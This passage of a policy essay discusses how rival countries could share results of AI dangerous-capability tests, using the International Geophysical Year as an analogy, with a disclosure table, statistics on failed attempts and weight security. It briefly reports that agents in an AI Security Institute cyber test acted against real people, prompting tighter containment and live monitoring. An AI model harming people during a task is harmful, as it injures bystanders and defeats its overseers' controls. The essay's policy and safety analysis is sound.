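| Success rate and time taken | Share within two weeks | They show the level of ability, but not how to reach it |
| New flaws found in real software | Delay until there is a fix, but tell the software's maker at once | A partner could use them too |
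| Design of the simulated network | Delay until both sides retire the test | Developers could train models on it |
| Instructions and tools that bring out a model's best performance | Withhold | They could directly improve a partner's cyberweapons |
| Working attack programs, full records of the attacks, and weights | Withhold | They are the weapon, or most of it |

The two-week limit comes from the form that IGY delegates proposed for research rocket flights. Number of attempts is on the list because a score means little without it. If a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as

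1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After ten failures that is 26%, and after a hundred it is 3%. A partner who reported only "the model failed" could be telling the truth and still be hiding a serious danger. One success is also ambiguous, as it was for the R-7. It proves that the model can do the task, but not that it can do it reliably.

The rules for containment are probably the best place to start. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, before resuming most of its work. The institute published this partly to help others. A joint test that caused a similar accident in the partner's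 country could end the programme.

Delays need a deadline, or they turn into permanent secrecy. For software flaws, the two sides could wait until the maker releases a fix, up to a set limit such as the 90 days many security researchers already use. Ninety days may be too short in some cases. Casper and colleagues say new AI models have abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and the makers have to repair them all.

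Each side would still have to believe the other's figures. They could check these by each running their private tests on the same open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. If the scores were close, the tests would probably be about equally hard. This would not prove that a partner had reported its secret models' scores honestly. Open-weight models are also about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so the comparison would be weakest for the newest dangers.

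The institute says of its latest results that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". This is a responsible way to withhold information, because readers know that there is more. The US government was less helpful when it finalised a voluntary testing framework in August. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not released the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. A foreign institute could not compare its scores with results from such tests.

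### Where the analogy fails

The most obvious difference is that an AI model is easier to copy than a rocket. A foreign engineer who saw the R-7 on its pad would still have needed factories and years of work to build one. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it as soon as the file is copied, given enough computers. Casper and colleagues point out that the risks spread irreversibly once weights are public, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. An AI programme would therefore have to guard its weights more strictly than the IGY's members guarded their launchers, since a single leak could be impossible to reverse. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could at least develop common standards for protecting weights, provided they did not reveal weaknesses in their existing security.

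Easy copying also has advantages. Britain's institute wrote Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and other countries' institutes have used it in a joint trial. They did not need special equipment delivered, whereas the Naval Research Laboratory had to fly special receivers out to its tracking stations.

Another problem is that private companies own most of the leading AI models, whereas in 1957 the governments that made promises to CSAGI also controlled the rockets. A government can offer a rival only what its companies have agreed to give it or what the law lets it demand, and the American tests are voluntary. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect, which hardly mattered to the IGY. An essay in APS News argued in January 2026 that obstacles to global science are now greater than in the Cold War, because the major powers see technology as the main area of both economic and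 security competition. This is persuasive for AI, although export controls are less severe than what Soviet geologists faced in 1949.

However, companies can sometimes do what governments cannot. Their researchers met in Singapore a year and a half before the two governments announced their dialogue. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese scientists have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety since 2017, though most of these papers have no foreign authors.

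The IGY is least useful as a guide to restraint, because it did not limit any weapon. Both countries kept building missiles throughout the Year, and its organisers never had to verify a promise to stop. People who want a treaty on dangerous AI need precedents from arms control, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews several. Some critics doubt that a joint AI project could restrain even its own research. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* argues that its managers would have to refuse every one of thousands of tempting research proposals, probably for decades.

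Rivals have worked together before to develop ways of checking a limit. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions with seismology, one of the IGY's sciences. The treaty they wanted to verify dated from 1974, 14 years earlier. Negotiators on AI would probably have to work much faster, if a test that takes five months to build can be out of date by its first use.
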